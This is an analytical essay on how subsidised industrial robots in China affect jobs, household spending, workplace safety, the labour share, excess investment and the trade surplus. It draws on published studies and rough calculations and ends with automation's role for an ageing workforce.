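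In this study, halving robot prices would raise the average firm's employment by only about half a percent. The study presents this as evidence that robots cause no net loss of jobs, which is fair for the firms it covers. The estimate is far below the 31.65 percent gain, but that figure describes firms that adopt robots, while this one describes the average firm when robots get cheaper. Still, a national employment boom from robots would require a much larger response than this.

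### Why the results differ

A firm is more likely to buy robots when its orders are growing, and a growing firm would have hired people anyway. A simple comparison of robot buyers with other firms therefore includes some hiring that robots did not cause. Acemoglu et al. (2025) point out that adopters in several countries were already more productive and often on a different growth path. Zhang tries to correct for this with an instrumental variable much like the one in the worker study.

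Acemoglu et al. also point out that firms that adopt robots may grow at the expense of their rivals, a problem that an instrument does not solve. French manufacturers that added robots hired more people, but each 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption by a firm's competitors cut employment at firms without robots by 2.5 percent, according to the World Economic Forum's *How Does Using Robots in Manufacturing Impact Employment?* (2020).

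A rough calculation can start from three assumptions. The first is that firms with robots employ 8.6 percent of an industry's workers, about the share that the 2015 survey of Guangdong and Hubei suggests. The second is that their rivals lose jobs at the French rate. The third is that adopters end up 31.65 percent ahead of those rivals in employment, as Zhang and colleagues estimate.

| | Change in own jobs | Change as a share of all jobs in the industry |
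|---|---|---|
| Firms with robots | +28.8% | +2.5% |
| Firms without robots | −2.2% | −2.0% |
| Whole industry | | +0.5% |

Under these assumptions, a 32 percent job gain for the adopters becomes a gain of half a percent for the industry. That gain would disappear if the rivals lost 2.7 percent of their jobs instead of 2.2 percent. The industry could also lose jobs that firm data tend to leave out, because firms that close leave the sample and firms that never open never enter it. Ma's study of subsidies found that in cities that subsidised robots, established firms were larger and there were fewer new manufacturers.

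Comparisons between provinces include rival firms in the same province. In the study by Xiao and co-authors, provincial employment rates rose as robots got cheaper. But mainland China has only 31 provinces, so nine years of data give at most 279 observations. The coastal provinces that bought the most robots also attracted the most investment and exported the most, which makes it very hard to separate the effect of robots from other sources of growth.

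Migration also distorts provincial figures. Suppose a province has 100 people of working age, 80 of them employed, and robots eliminate five jobs. If the five workers stay, the employment rate falls from 80 to 75 percent. If they return to their home province, it falls only to 78.9 percent, because the working-age population also shrinks, to 95. The rest of the loss appears in the figures for their home province, which may have hardly any robots.

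In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) compared 296 prefectures, areas roughly equivalent to cities, from 2010 to 2016 to test whether robots softened the effect of slowing exports on jobs. (This is a different Ma from the one who studied subsidies.) They measured robots by what local firms had imported up to 2010. Employment growth was about 0.16 percentage points higher in a prefecture at the 75th percentile for robots than in one at the 25th. Firms in places with more robots sold more within China and hired more managers with college degrees.

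This result is weak evidence about robots' overall effect on jobs. The 0.16 points apply at the average yearly change in exports, which was still a rise of 61 dollars per worker. The robot data are also puzzling because Ma and colleagues report about 15 robots per 1,000 workers in 2010, while the revised IFR figures show only about 8 per 1,000 manufacturing employees in 2020, after a decade of rapid growth. The customs categories probably include a lot of handling equipment that the IFR leaves out.

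The worker survey is the strongest evidence on how robots affected households, and the provincial comparisons are the weakest. The survey includes people whose employers bought robots, people whose employers lost business to firms with robots, and people who no longer work. It is more reliable on the direction of the effect and on who lost most than on the size of the effect. The firm studies are good evidence that firms that adopt robots grow and hire more educated people, but they can't show what happens to total employment.

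The worker survey's comparison between cities misses gains that reach the whole country, such as cheaper goods, so it may overstate the national loss. The survey's job data end in 2016, when China had about a seventh of the robots it has now. Workers in 2026 may find it easier to get another job because there are fewer young people, or harder because the economy is growing more slowly.

None of these estimates separates subsidised robots from unsubsidised ones. Robots bought only because of a subsidy barely cut costs. If the average robot in a Chinese city reduced employment, these subsidy-dependent robots probably did somewhat more harm per machine.

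### Family spending, borrowing and children

Despite the lost jobs, families in more exposed cities did not cut their spending, according to *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the worker study that also looked at the workers' households. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure increased consumption per person by an estimated 2 percent. The margin of error runs from a fall of less than 1 percent to a rise of about 5 percent, so a large fall is unlikely. Savings showed no clear change.

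Giuntella and colleagues attribute this to household borrowing. The share of households with debts other than a mortgage rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of 19.5 percent, and the amount owed rose by about 11 percent. Households borrowed from banks as well as from friends and relatives.

Extra borrowing would cover little more than a third of one year's lost earnings. Average debt was about 2,800 yuan per person, so an 11 percent increase is about 310 yuan. At average earnings, a 5.4-percentage-point fall in employment costs about 1,650 yuan a year per worker, or roughly 820 yuan per family member if half of them work. Other family members may have worked more to make up some of the difference, and the estimate of lost jobs may be too high. The borrowing estimate is also shaky, because four-fifths of households had no such debt and the result depends on how the calculation treats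 zeros.

Ma and colleagues found that household consumption grew more in prefectures with more robots, although they caution against reading much into this result. Neither study supports the claim that robots lowered consumption in the places that adopted them. The two studies are the most direct evidence against the critics' argument, but they have two gaps. If a car maker's robots take customers from a plant in another city, the spending lost there will not show up in the car maker's city. The data also come from years when house prices were mostly rising and families could borrow with some confidence. House prices have fallen since 2021, so a family that loses a wage now may well cut its spending.

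Robots also affected how many children workers had and how they raised them. Workers in more exposed cities had about 1 percent fewer children. Their children were 4.3 percentage points more likely to attend after-school classes, up from an average of 17.6 percent, mostly in subjects such as maths, Chinese and English. Parents also spent more days a week with their children, often taking over from grandparents. Giuntella and colleagues suggest that parents were preparing their children to compete with robots for work. Total spending on education did not clearly change.

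### Safety and health

Robots often take over dangerous work, such as welding or feeding a press. *Robots as Guardians* (Luo, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect on safety in Chinese cities, using a measure of exposure similar to the one above. Between 2013 and 2019, serious workplace accidents fell from 0.218 to 0.040 per 1,000 people, and deaths fell from 0.045 to 0.022. One more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 0.25 fewer accidents and 0.035 fewer deaths per 1,000 people.

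Officials have reasons to hide accidents, so Luo and colleagues checked the official counts against a household survey on recent injuries and work-related illness. They also counted searches on Baidu, China's main search engine, for how to certify a workplace injury or claim compensation. Both sources also suggested that work became safer as robots spread. Older and less educated workers in physically demanding factory jobs benefited most. Nearly all the improvement came from existing occupations getting safer, rather than from people moving to other jobs or out of work.

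The size of the effect on deaths is not believable, however. Luo and colleagues credit robots with more than 70 percent of the fall in deaths. In a country of 1.4 billion people, that would mean robots save at least 22,000 lives a year, or one for every 28 robots added over the period. Many of China's fatal work accidents happen in construction, mining and road transport, which use hardly any industrial robots. Stricter safety rules and the closure of dangerous mines and plants probably explain much of the fall. The improvement in factory injuries, which also appears in the household survey, is much easier to believe.

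Liu, Luo and Seamans (2023), in *Pain or Anxiety?*, studied manufacturing workers in 52 prefectures between 2000 and 2015, using Japanese robot adoption as an instrument for exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure lowered the chance that a worker had been ill or injured in the previous four weeks by about 0.7 percentage points. Muscle pain, rashes and coughs also became less common. Younger and less educated workers benefited most.

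Liu and colleagues used the same family survey as the employment study and found more mental stress among manufacturing workers where robots spread. The effect was largest for older and less educated workers, who were also the most likely to lose their jobs.

These results on physical health conflict with the earlier finding that robots harmed the physical and mental health of manufacturing workers. The difference may come from what each study measured, since recent injuries can fall while longer hours wear people down. Both studies of manufacturing workers could also leave out people who had left the industry. If factories with robots let their least healthy workers go, the remaining workforce would look healthier even if nobody's health had improved.

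Households benefit from fewer injuries, but income and consumption statistics do not include this benefit. It belongs, along with lost wages, in any judgement of whether workers are better off.

### The effect on the national labour share

None of the Chinese studies measures how robots affected the labour share of the whole economy. In the earlier example, a five-point fall in the labour share across all of manufacturing would lower the economy-wide share by 1.25 points. A five-point fall is plausible for firms that adopt robots, because the labour share of French firms that did so fell by 4 to 6 percentage points while that of other firms did not change, according to the World Economic Forum.

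For the whole country, 1.25 points is probably too high, since many firms still have no robots. But adopters also gain market share, which shifts output to firms that pay a smaller share of it in wages. Suppose adopters start with half of manufacturing's value added, and that their labour share is 45 percent, against 50 percent at other firms.

| What happens | Fall in manufacturing's labour share, points | Fall in the national labour share, points |
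|---|---|---|
| All firms' labour shares fall by 5 points | 5.0 | 1.25 |
| Only adopters' labour shares fall by 5 points | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| The same, and adopters grow to 60% of value added | 3.5 | 0.9 |

It seems reasonable to guess that robots in manufacturing lowered the labour share by around one percentage point. This guess leaves out any effect on pay in other sectors. Factory workers who lose their jobs and look for work in shops or delivery may hold down wages there. But services usually pay out more of their value added in wages than factories do, so the labour share may rise if services grow faster than manufacturing.

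Scaling up the worker survey instead gives a much larger number. If total wages fell by 7 percent in every city, output did not change, and wages were half of GDP, the labour share would fall by 3.5 points. This is too high because the estimate compares cities with one another, output did grow, and the fall in total wages is itself uncertain.

### Which came first

Households' share of the economy fell well before robots became common in China, as the table shows.

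| | 1995 to 2010 | 2010 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in household consumption share, points of GDP | −11 | +5 |
| Robots installed in the final year | 15,000 | 354,000 |
| Robots in use at the end | fewer than 127,000 | about 2.4 million |

Luo and colleagues report a stock of 127,000 robots in 2013, which must have been larger than the stock in 2010. Even that many robots could not have reduced households' share by much. At 15 workers per robot, they would have replaced 1.9 million people, or about 2 percent of China's factory workers. If manufacturing wages were an eighth of GDP and none of those people found other work, the lost wages would be about a quarter of a percent of GDP, compared with an 11-point fall in the household consumption share.

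The timing therefore rules out robots as a major cause of the original fall. Robot subsidies are an even less likely cause, since only two cities offered them in 2014. The explanations from Pettis and the IMF fit the decline better, such as cheap credit for producers, restrained wages and weak social insurance.

South Korea and Japan have far more robots per factory worker than China, and household and government consumption together make up a much larger share of their GDP. A country can evidently have both many robots and high consumption, provided that wages, taxes and social insurance pass enough of the output on to households.

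The effect of robots is harder to determine after 2010. Household income rose from 56 to 62 percent of national income between 2010 and 2020 while the number of robots grew rapidly, but this does not show that robots helped. Wages were rising quickly as young workers became scarcer, which raised households' share. The study of minimum wages by Freeman and colleagues suggests that rising wages also gave firms a reason to automate. Households' share could have risen faster with fewer robots.

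If each robot does the work of 15 people, the 2.03 million robots China had in 2024 would do the work of 30 million, a quarter of the factory workforce. If none of those people had found other work and output had not grown, the lost wages would equal about 3 percent of GDP. The true loss must be far smaller, because output did grow and most displaced workers eventually find other work. If robots lowered the labour share by about one percentage point, as the rough estimate above suggests, and households lost the same amount of income, the household share of income might have risen by seven points without robots instead of six.

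## Whether subsidized automation adds to excess investment and the trade surplus

If automation leaves Chinese households with less to spend, factories have to find other buyers or run below capacity. Subsidies can make those buyers harder to find by paying for factories that investors would not otherwise have built. The result is excess investment, whose output firms cannot sell at prices that cover its cost.

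### How subsidies create capacity that the market would not

As a hypothetical example, suppose a robot costs 150,000 yuan in parts and labour, and a plant that can make 30,000 robots a year costs 2.1 billion yuan a year to pay for. At full capacity the plant adds 70,000 yuan to the cost of each robot, so investors will build it only if they expect a price of at least 220,000 yuan.

If a city pays 20 percent of the cost of the plant, the firm breaks even at a price of 206,000 yuan, even though the product costs the country 220,000 yuan to make.

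The losses grow when several cities do the same thing. Suppose buyers want 100,000 robots a year and five cities each back a plant. Together the plants can make 150,000, so on average they run at two-thirds of capacity. Any price above 150,000 yuan helps to pay for the plant, so firms cut prices to win orders from each other. If the price falls to 200,000 yuan, each plant's accounts look like this:

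| One plant, selling 20,000 robots a year | Billion yuan |
|---|---|
| Sales | 4.00 |
| Parts and labour | 3.00 |
| Left over to pay for the plant | 1.00 |
| Cost of the plant after the city's grant | 1.68 |
| Loss | 0.68 |

The firm loses 0.68 billion yuan a year by staying open, but it would lose the full 1.68 billion if it closed and could not sell the plant. It stays open as long as someone lends it enough to cover the loss. The city has reason to help, since a closure would eliminate jobs, reduce tax revenue and leave local banks with bad loans. The price can therefore stay below full cost for years.

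Cities often choose the same industries because national plans set the same priorities for all of them. The Economist's *China's weak investment numbers may reflect politics, not performance* describes "arms races" between provincial and city governments that want local champions in fashionable industries. As with robot subsidies, much of the cost falls elsewhere, in this case on rival firms that get lower prices for their goods. Chinese officials call the resulting competition *neijuan*, or "involution".

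### Robot makers

Robot making has some of these features. Ma found that subsidies drew in many new robot makers. The subsidies also favor local suppliers, which helps small producers survive. China's output of industrial robots is still growing quickly and was 26.0 percent higher in October 2026 than a year earlier, according to Peng.

At least 29 firms in the wider robotics industry have also gone bankrupt, dissolved or stopped operating since 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Nearly 30 Chinese Robotics Firms Go Under in Last Two Years*. Infore Robotics, which made industrial robots, was valued at 500 million dollars ten months after its founding in 2020. It never sold many robots, and it entered bankruptcy liquidation in July 2026.

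A price war in China has halved the cost of humanoid robot hands, though prices of high-precision parts have held up better (Liao 2026, *China's price war cuts humanoid robot hand costs in half*). Humanoid robot makers' sales rose in the first half of 2026, but heavy research spending kept them from making a profit, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers' Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half*.

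This is only weak evidence of excess investment. New industries usually have many failures, and most of the firms that closed had raised money from venture capital funds or large technology companies. The closures also suggest that weak robot firms can fail, and excess capacity lasts when such firms can't. Research spending can produce losses even when every robot sells for more than it costs to make. In 2025, foreign suppliers' robot sales in China grew faster than Chinese makers' sales, which would be surprising if Chinese makers were oversupplying the market.

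Solar power is a much clearer case. Sorensen reports in *China Says It Has Too Much Competition* that China makes enough panels to meet its projected domestic demand five to eight times over, and that many of the producers are going bankrupt. Even a large rise in Chinese household spending would not absorb that many panels.

### What shipbuilding subsidies achieved

The best test of how Chinese subsidies affect capacity comes from shipbuilding, which became a priority industry in the five-year plan for 2006 to 2010. In *Industrial Policy Implementation*, Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025) studied shipyards in China, Japan and South Korea from 1998 to 2014. No data on the subsidies existed, so they inferred the subsidies from how Chinese yards' costs changed after the policies began. They built a model in which yards decide whether to open, invest, produce or close, and ran it with and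 without the subsidies.

Subsidies between 2006 and 2013 totaled about 624 billion yuan at 2000 prices, compared with industry revenue of about 1,360 billion yuan. The table shows the model's estimates for those years.

| | With subsidies | Without subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| New Chinese shipyards | 143 | 64 |
| Chinese shipyards that closed | 38 | 43 |
| Investment by Chinese yards, billion yuan | 80 | 33 |
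| South Korea's share of the world market, % | 39 | 48 |
| Japan's share of the world market, % | 20 | 23 |

About 70 percent of the extra Chinese output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. The added supply lowered prices, and after 2009 bulk carriers, which carry cargo such as coal and grain, sold for almost 17 percent less than they otherwise would have. Without the subsidies, Chinese yards would have produced 19 percent more per unit of capital during the slump of 2009 to 2013. Many of the new yards later closed, and by 2020 the number of active yards was almost half its 2009 peak.

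Over the long run, each 100 yuan of subsidy raised Chinese shipbuilders' profits by only 18 yuan. Including Chinese shipowners' savings from lower prices raises the return only to 24 yuan. Shipowners around the world saved 290 billion yuan, but Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of orders, so Chinese taxpayers were largely paying to make ships cheaper for foreigners.

The return depended heavily on the kind of subsidy:

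| Subsidy used on its own | Examples | Extra profit per 100 yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Cheap long-term loans, faster tax deductions for equipment | 74 |
| Production | Cheap steel, export credit | 50 |
| Entry | Cheap coastal land, quick licences | 32 |

Entry subsidies did the worst of the three types because they attracted small, high-cost shipyards, while most of the investment and production subsidies went to efficient ones. Combining all three types kept too many shipyards open, so the full package did worse than any one type alone.

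China's grants, loans and tax breaks for robots and other equipment resemble its investment subsidies for shipbuilding, which wasted the least of the shipbuilding subsidies but still returned less than they cost. Ma's study suggests that the equipment subsidies mostly help existing firms. Cheap land and start-up money for robot makers look more like the entry subsidies for shipbuilders. Subsidies for buying robots are therefore less likely than subsidies for making them to repeat the waste seen in shipbuilding.

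The return on subsidies also depends on their timing. The government spent about 90 percent of the shipbuilding money during the boom of 2006 to 2008. In the model, production and investment subsidies returned 38 yuan per 100 spent in the boom and 70 in the slump, when yards had idle docks and only the better ones were still operating. China's current equipment grants come at a time of weak investment, which counts in their favour.

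Supporters of robot subsidies can argue that robots may bring gains that ships did not. Barwick and colleagues found no evidence that the shipbuilding industry as a whole learned to build ships more cheaply as output grew, and limited evidence that other industries benefited. Robots might bring both kinds of gain, since Chinese suppliers have made them cheaper and other manufacturers use them. If these gains are large, robot subsidies could return more than they cost, but nobody has measured the gains as carefully, and the IMF's estimate of the productivity loss leaves them out.

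The shipbuilding estimates are somewhat uncertain because the method treats any fall in Chinese costs that the model doesn't otherwise explain as an effect of subsidies. Entry subsidies, 431 billion of the total, also include faster licensing that cost the state little. The direction of the results seems more reliable than the 18 percent return.

### The campaign against involution

Since 2025, Chinese leaders have tried to stop price wars. In July that year, the Communist Party's top economic policy body promised to rein them in and to support the "orderly exit" of outdated capacity, according to *China's fixed asset investment*, an analysis by the research firm Trivium China. Investment in electrical equipment, which includes solar panels and batteries, then fell 12.7 percent, and investment in chemicals fell 14.3 percent. Car makers still increased their investment, although regulators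 had also told them to stop cutting prices.

Much of the campaign deals with prices. The market regulator handled 29,000 cases of cheap, substandard goods in the first eight months of 2026, its spokesperson Shu Wei told reporters. It is also preparing a revision of the Price Law. In August, eight makers of polysilicon, the main material in solar panels, pledged not to sell below a cost benchmark, according to *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales* (Zhang, 2026).

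In September the government explained how to calculate cost when judging whether a firm is selling too cheaply. Officials should normally use the firm's own production cost, or the industry average if they cannot work that out, according to Xinhua's *China moves to curb disorderly low-price competition in key industrial products* (2026). An official at the planning agency said irrational competition was still prominent in some industries.

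A minimum price based on each firm's own cost lets efficient producers undercut the others, which gives firms another reason to automate. It does less to remove capacity. If five robot plants can make 150,000 robots and buyers want 100,000, a minimum price stops the price war but leaves a third of the capacity idle. It could even keep weak firms in business, since stronger rivals can't drive them out as quickly. Liu Min, the market regulator's chief engineer, said in September that regulators issue capacity warnings in industries such as batteries. But cities still have the same reasons to back local plants.

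Li Wei argues in CKGSB Knowledge's *Anti-Involution, Overcapacity and China's Domestic Demand Problem* that weak demand at home is a deeper problem than overcapacity, and Sorensen makes a similar argument. This is plausible for cars and household goods, which Chinese families would buy more of if they had more money, but less convincing for solar panels.

### The fall in investment in 2026

Excess capacity usually follows a period of very high investment, but Chinese investment is now falling. Fixed-asset investment, which covers spending on buildings, infrastructure and equipment, was 8.1 percent lower in the first ten months of 2026 than a year earlier. In October alone it fell 16.9 percent (Yu 2026, *China's Fixed-Asset Investment Decline Deepens*). The table gives official figures from Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026).

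| Investment, January to October 2026 | Change from a year earlier, % |
|---|---|
| Property development | −21.6 |
| Infrastructure | −5.1 |
| Manufacturing | −2.9 |
| Integrated circuits (chips) | +13.8 |
| Electronic circuits | +59.6 |
| Equipment and tools, all industries | +8.9 |

High-technology manufacturing output grew 17.6 percent in October from a year earlier, while output for industry as a whole grew 4.8 percent.

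Equipment purchases added 1.5 percentage points to total investment growth. This implies that they made up about 17 percent of investment a year earlier and all other investment fell by about 11.5 percent. Chinese firms and governments are building much less and buying more machines, which is roughly what the equipment subsidies encourage.

The 354,000 robots installed in 2025 cost about 100 billion yuan at Ma's average price of 280,000 yuan. That is little more than 1 percent of a year's spending on equipment, so robots can hardly explain a rise or fall in total investment.

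### Why GDP shows a different picture

Gross capital formation, the investment figure in GDP, grew in 2026. Domestic demand accounted for more than 70 percent of economic growth in the first three quarters, according to the statistics bureau's briefing in National Business Daily. Household and government consumption accounted for 46.7 percent of growth, according to Yicai's *Final Consumption Contributed 46.7 Percent of Growth in the First Three Quarters* (2026). Capital formation therefore accounted for more than 23 percent, or about 1.1 points of the 4.6 percent growth. Since it makes up about 39 percent of GDP, it must have grown by nearly 3 percent after inflation.

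Fixed-asset investment counts projects of at least 5 million yuan and all property development, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *Investment in Fixed Assets in 2025*. According to Trivium China, it also includes spending on land, second-hand equipment and company takeovers, none of which adds to the country's stock of capital. Capital formation excludes this spending but includes changes in firms' stocks of unsold goods. A company that pays 1 billion yuan for land and 1 billion for a new factory has made 2 billion yuan of fixed-asset investment but only 1 billion of capital formation.

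Fixed-asset investment is also measured in current prices, while the growth of capital formation is usually adjusted for inflation. Falling prices explained part of the gap between the two measures in 2025. In the third quarter, fixed-asset investment fell 6.6 percent in current prices but only about 3.7 percent after adjusting for producer prices. Producer prices have risen in 2026, so the same adjustment makes the fall larger, at more than 10 percent.

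These differences look too small to account for the whole gap. If capital formation had fallen 8.1 percent in yuan while GDP grew 5.6 percent, its share of GDP would have dropped by about five points in a year. The share of consumption or the trade surplus would have had to rise to match. But household spending per person rose only 3.6 percent, more slowly than GDP, and the current account surplus has not grown by nearly five points. Much of the reported fall must therefore be in spending that GDP does not count as investment, or come from unreliable reports.

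Economists disagree about how unreliable the investment data are. Goldman Sachs judged most of the 2025 decline in reported investment to be a correction of earlier over-reporting, according to the Oman Observer's *Historic shift underway in China's economy*. Andrew Batson of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics suspects that local governments have under-reported investment to look as if they are fighting involution, The Economist reports. Rhodium Group also doubts the data, but its *China's Economy* (2025) concludes that investment really is declining substantially.

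Some of the decline is certainly real. The property sector has been shrinking for five years, reducing demand for steel, glass and cement. Yu reports that shortages of suitable local projects and local government money have held back infrastructure. In 2025 local governments also used money meant for investment to repay hidden debts. One Chinese securities firm estimated the amount at about 400 billion yuan, enough to explain half the slowdown. Officials attribute the 2026 fall to a new stage of economic development and industrial restructuring.

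### Does "excess investment" still describe the problem?

Capacity can keep growing while investment falls. If a country has factories worth 100 yuan that lose 6 yuan of value a year, and it invests 10 yuan, its capacity grows by 4 yuan. If investment then falls by 2.9 percent, capacity still grows by about 3.7 yuan. Chinese manufacturers can therefore invest less each year and still add capacity faster than households increase their spending.

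Whether that capacity is excessive depends on the price of its output. This year's rise in producer prices and profits is evidence against a general glut. But input prices rose 7.9 percent in the year to October, faster than producer prices, so many firms that buy materials probably have thinner margins. The official purchasing managers' index for manufacturing was 49.3 in October, just below the 50 that separates growth from contraction. China Daily's *China's economy remains broadly stable in October* (2026) reports that the statistics bureau still considers domestic demand insufficient.

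The term "excess investment" still fits solar power, and probably parts of the chemical and battery industries. It doesn't currently fit electronics well, because foreign buyers are taking the output. Electronics accounted for 43.7 percent of the growth in industrial output, according to an August report by Yicai. Much of the new investment in circuits and chips therefore depends on continued foreign demand. If that demand weakens before the new plants have paid for themselves, investment that looks profitable in 2026 will turn out to have been excessive.

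The more lasting problem for the economy as a whole is that output grows faster than household spending, as it did in the first three quarters of 2026. Manufacturing's share of GDP rose by 0.6 points to 25.7 percent over that period. If household consumption was 40 percent of GDP in 2025 and spending grew as the survey suggests, its share would fall to a little over 39 percent in 2026. Income per person rose 5.3 percent, faster than spending, so households spent a smaller part of their income than a year earlier.

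### What foreign buyers absorb

China exported goods worth 26.0 trillion yuan in the first ten months of 2026, 17.6 percent more than a year earlier, according to Peng. Exports rose by about 3.9 trillion yuan, while retail sales of consumer goods in China rose by only 0.4 trillion over the same months.

Imports grew even faster than exports, by 23.6 percent, to 18.8 trillion yuan. The goods trade surplus therefore grew only about 4 percent, to about 7.2 trillion yuan, which was slower than GDP growth. Much of the extra export revenue went to imports such as energy and the parts that exporters need.

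The surplus matters more for growth than this comparison suggests. Net exports contributed nearly 30 percent of growth, or about 1.3 percentage points, and domestic demand contributed the rest. Because world energy prices rose in 2026, China paid more for its imports without getting more. This held down the surplus in yuan but not its contribution to growth, because GDP growth measures volumes.

The current account, which covers more than goods trade, shows a larger surplus than in 2025. *China posts current account surplus in Q2* (Zhu, 2026) reports a surplus of 195.1 billion dollars in the second quarter, and Yicai's *Third-Quarter Current Account Surplus Was 1,872.2 Billion Yuan* (2026) reports 276.1 billion dollars in the third. The surplus for the first three quarters was 4.48 trillion yuan, or 4.2 percent of GDP, compared with the IMF's estimate of 3.3 percent for all of 2025. The goods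 surplus was barely larger than a year earlier, so part of the increase is probably due to the IMF's estimate being too low.

### How much of this comes from automation

World demand for electronics seems to be the main reason Chinese exports grew so fast in 2026. Exports of machinery and electrical goods, a category that includes computers, chips and cars, rose 25.2 percent. These goods make up about 60 percent of Chinese exports, so they accounted for roughly 15 of the 17.6 percentage points of total export growth. All other exports grew only about 6 percent. Data centres need servers, circuit boards and power equipment, and Chinese factories would have sold more of these even without extra robots.

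The exchange rate worked in the other direction. According to Yicai, the yuan rose about 4.3 percent against the dollar in the first three quarters, which makes Chinese goods more expensive abroad. Producer prices also rose. But years of falling prices before 2026 had made Chinese goods unusually cheap, and exporters may still benefit from customers they won then.

Weak demand at home affects the trade surplus more than it affects export growth. When families buy fewer cars and appliances, they also buy fewer imported goods, and manufacturers look for customers abroad. The fall in property investment has a similar effect, because producers can export the steel and machinery that builders no longer need.

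The share of export growth that comes from automation must be estimated indirectly. If each of the 354,000 robots installed in 2025 replaced 15 workers, the high estimate by Freeman and colleagues, and each worker cost 100,000 yuan a year, firms would save 531 billion yuan, or about 1.5 percent of manufacturing's value added. If firms passed all of these savings on in lower prices, and foreign buyers bought 3 percent more for each 1 percent price cut, exports would rise by about 4.4 percent, a quarter of the actual growth.

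This is close to an upper limit, because many robots replace far fewer people and firms keep some of the savings. By a rough estimate from Ma's model, subsidies explain only about a fifth to two-fifths of Chinese robot purchases. Subsidised robots therefore account for less than two points of the 17.6, and probably much less.

Cheaper exports do not by themselves create a trade surplus, because a country that earns more abroad can also import more. Automation raises the surplus only if it raises national saving or reduces investment. If robots lowered the labour share by about one point, as the earlier estimate suggests, household consumption would be about 0.6 percent of GDP lower and, with everything else unchanged, the surplus would be larger by the same amount. Subsidised robots would account for 0.1 to 0.25 percent of GDP of that increase, compared with a total surplus of 4.2 percent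 of GDP.

Industrial policy as a whole probably has a much larger effect than robot subsidies alone. The IMF recommends cutting support for firms by 2 percent of GDP. If the government gave that money to households and they spent two-thirds of it, consumption would rise by 1.3 percent of GDP, at least five times the estimated effect of subsidised robots. None of these estimates includes AI software, for which nobody has comparable data.

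### How trading partners have responded

Foreign governments have reacted mainly to particular products, especially electric cars. In 2024 the United States raised its tariff on Chinese electric cars to 100 percent. The European Union added duties of up to 35.3 percent on electric cars made in China, after an investigation into subsidies such as cheap loans and land. These duties differ by company because they are meant to offset the subsidy each receives.

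Duties of this kind can turn a Chinese subsidy into revenue for a foreign government. If China gives a car maker the equivalent of 20,000 yuan per exported car and Europe charges a duty of the same amount, the price to European buyers does not change. Chinese taxpayers have in effect paid European treasuries 20,000 yuan per car. The firm still sells cars in Europe, but Chinese households get little in return.

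Tariffs have not stopped Chinese exports from growing. Trade with the mostly developing countries in China's Belt and Road programme grew 18.5 percent in the first ten months of 2026, slightly less than the 20.0 percent for all Chinese trade, so exporters have not simply shifted to poorer markets. Chinese brands made up more than 60 percent of world sales of electric and hybrid cars in the first eight months of the year, though many of those cars were sold in China.

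China's foreign exchange regulator has rejected foreign complaints about the surplus, pointing out that Chinese outbound investment has averaged more than 500 billion dollars a year recently (Wang 2026, *China Defends Export-Fueled Surplus*). Some of this money builds factories that employ people in other countries. But any country with a current account surplus acquires assets abroad, so the outflow alone is weak evidence on whether the surplus harms China's trading partners.

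Robots may become the subject of the next trade dispute. Greeven (2026), in *'China shock 3.0' is coming. And it'll be AI-powered robots*, expects AI-powered industrial, humanoid and service robots to be the next wave of Chinese exports, after cheap consumer goods and then electric cars. Chinese robots would compete with German and Japanese robot makers but cut costs for the many foreign factories that buy robots, including those that compete with Chinese exporters. A tariff on robots would therefore hurt some of the manufacturers that tariffs on cars protect.

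## The case for automation in an ageing country

Supporters of subsidised automation start from China's shrinking workforce. *Population Aging and Pension Reforms in China*, an IMF working paper by Bonthuis, Cao and Freudenberg (2026), projects that the number of people aged 20 to 60 will fall from 840 million in 2024 to 614 million by 2050, or about 1.2 percent a year. In 2024 China had 21 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age. That ratio will pass 25 by 2029, according to Zang's *Can Beijing Preserve Growth and Stability amid Rapid Demographic Change?*, and the IMF paper projects that it will double by 2041. The doubling would take 17 years, compared with 19 for a similar one in Japan.

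If fewer workers are to support more pensioners without anyone becoming poorer, each worker has to produce more. Machines are an obvious way to achieve that.

### How fast output per worker has to grow

The required growth follows from an identity:

growth in output per person = growth in output per worker + growth in the workforce − growth in the population

China's population is falling more slowly than its workforce because retirees leave the workforce but remain in the population. Rhodium Group's *China's demographic future* estimates that the population will fall by nearly 60 million between 2026 and 2035, or about 0.4 percent a year, even if births hold at their 2025 level. The table applies that rate to two paths for the workforce.

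| Growth in output per person, % a year | Output per worker must grow by, if the workforce shrinks 1.2% a year | Output per worker must grow by, if the workforce is steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | −0.4 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 4.3 | 5.1 | 3.9 |

The last row is roughly what Beijing needs. It wants to double GDP per person between 2020 and 2035, according to CIIP, an industrial policy research group at Cambridge University. IMF figures show that GDP grew by 30 percent from 2020 to 2025, so output per person must grow about 4.3 percent a year until 2035. China's output per worker grew 4.2 percent in 2023, down from 7.7 percent in 2013, according to The Star's *How China can turn its demographic challenge into economic edge* (2024). That pace would be enough if the workforce held steady, but not if it shrinks.

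Paying for pensions takes much less growth than this. Suppose each worker produces 100 yuan and each older person receives 40. With 21 older people per 100 workers, pensions cost each worker about 8.5 yuan. With 42, they cost 17, so the worker keeps 83 yuan instead of 91.5. If output per worker and pensions both grew 0.6 percent a year over the 17 years, workers would be no worse off at the end. Getting the extra output to workers and pension funds is harder than producing it.

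How China's workforce changes depends partly on the retirement age, which the country began raising in 2025. RAND's *China's Retirement Reform and the 2035 Statutory Working-Age Window* (2026) estimates that the reform will keep the number of people below retirement age roughly flat until the mid-2030s, with 48 million more of them in 2035 than under the old rules. On this estimate, China has about ten years before the worker shortage its planners fear.

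RAND adds that the benefit depends on whether people go on working. Robots could make that harder, since workers aged 45 to 59 lost the most jobs in the cities where robots spread fastest. Paying employers to replace workers at 55 works against a policy of keeping them in the workforce until 63.

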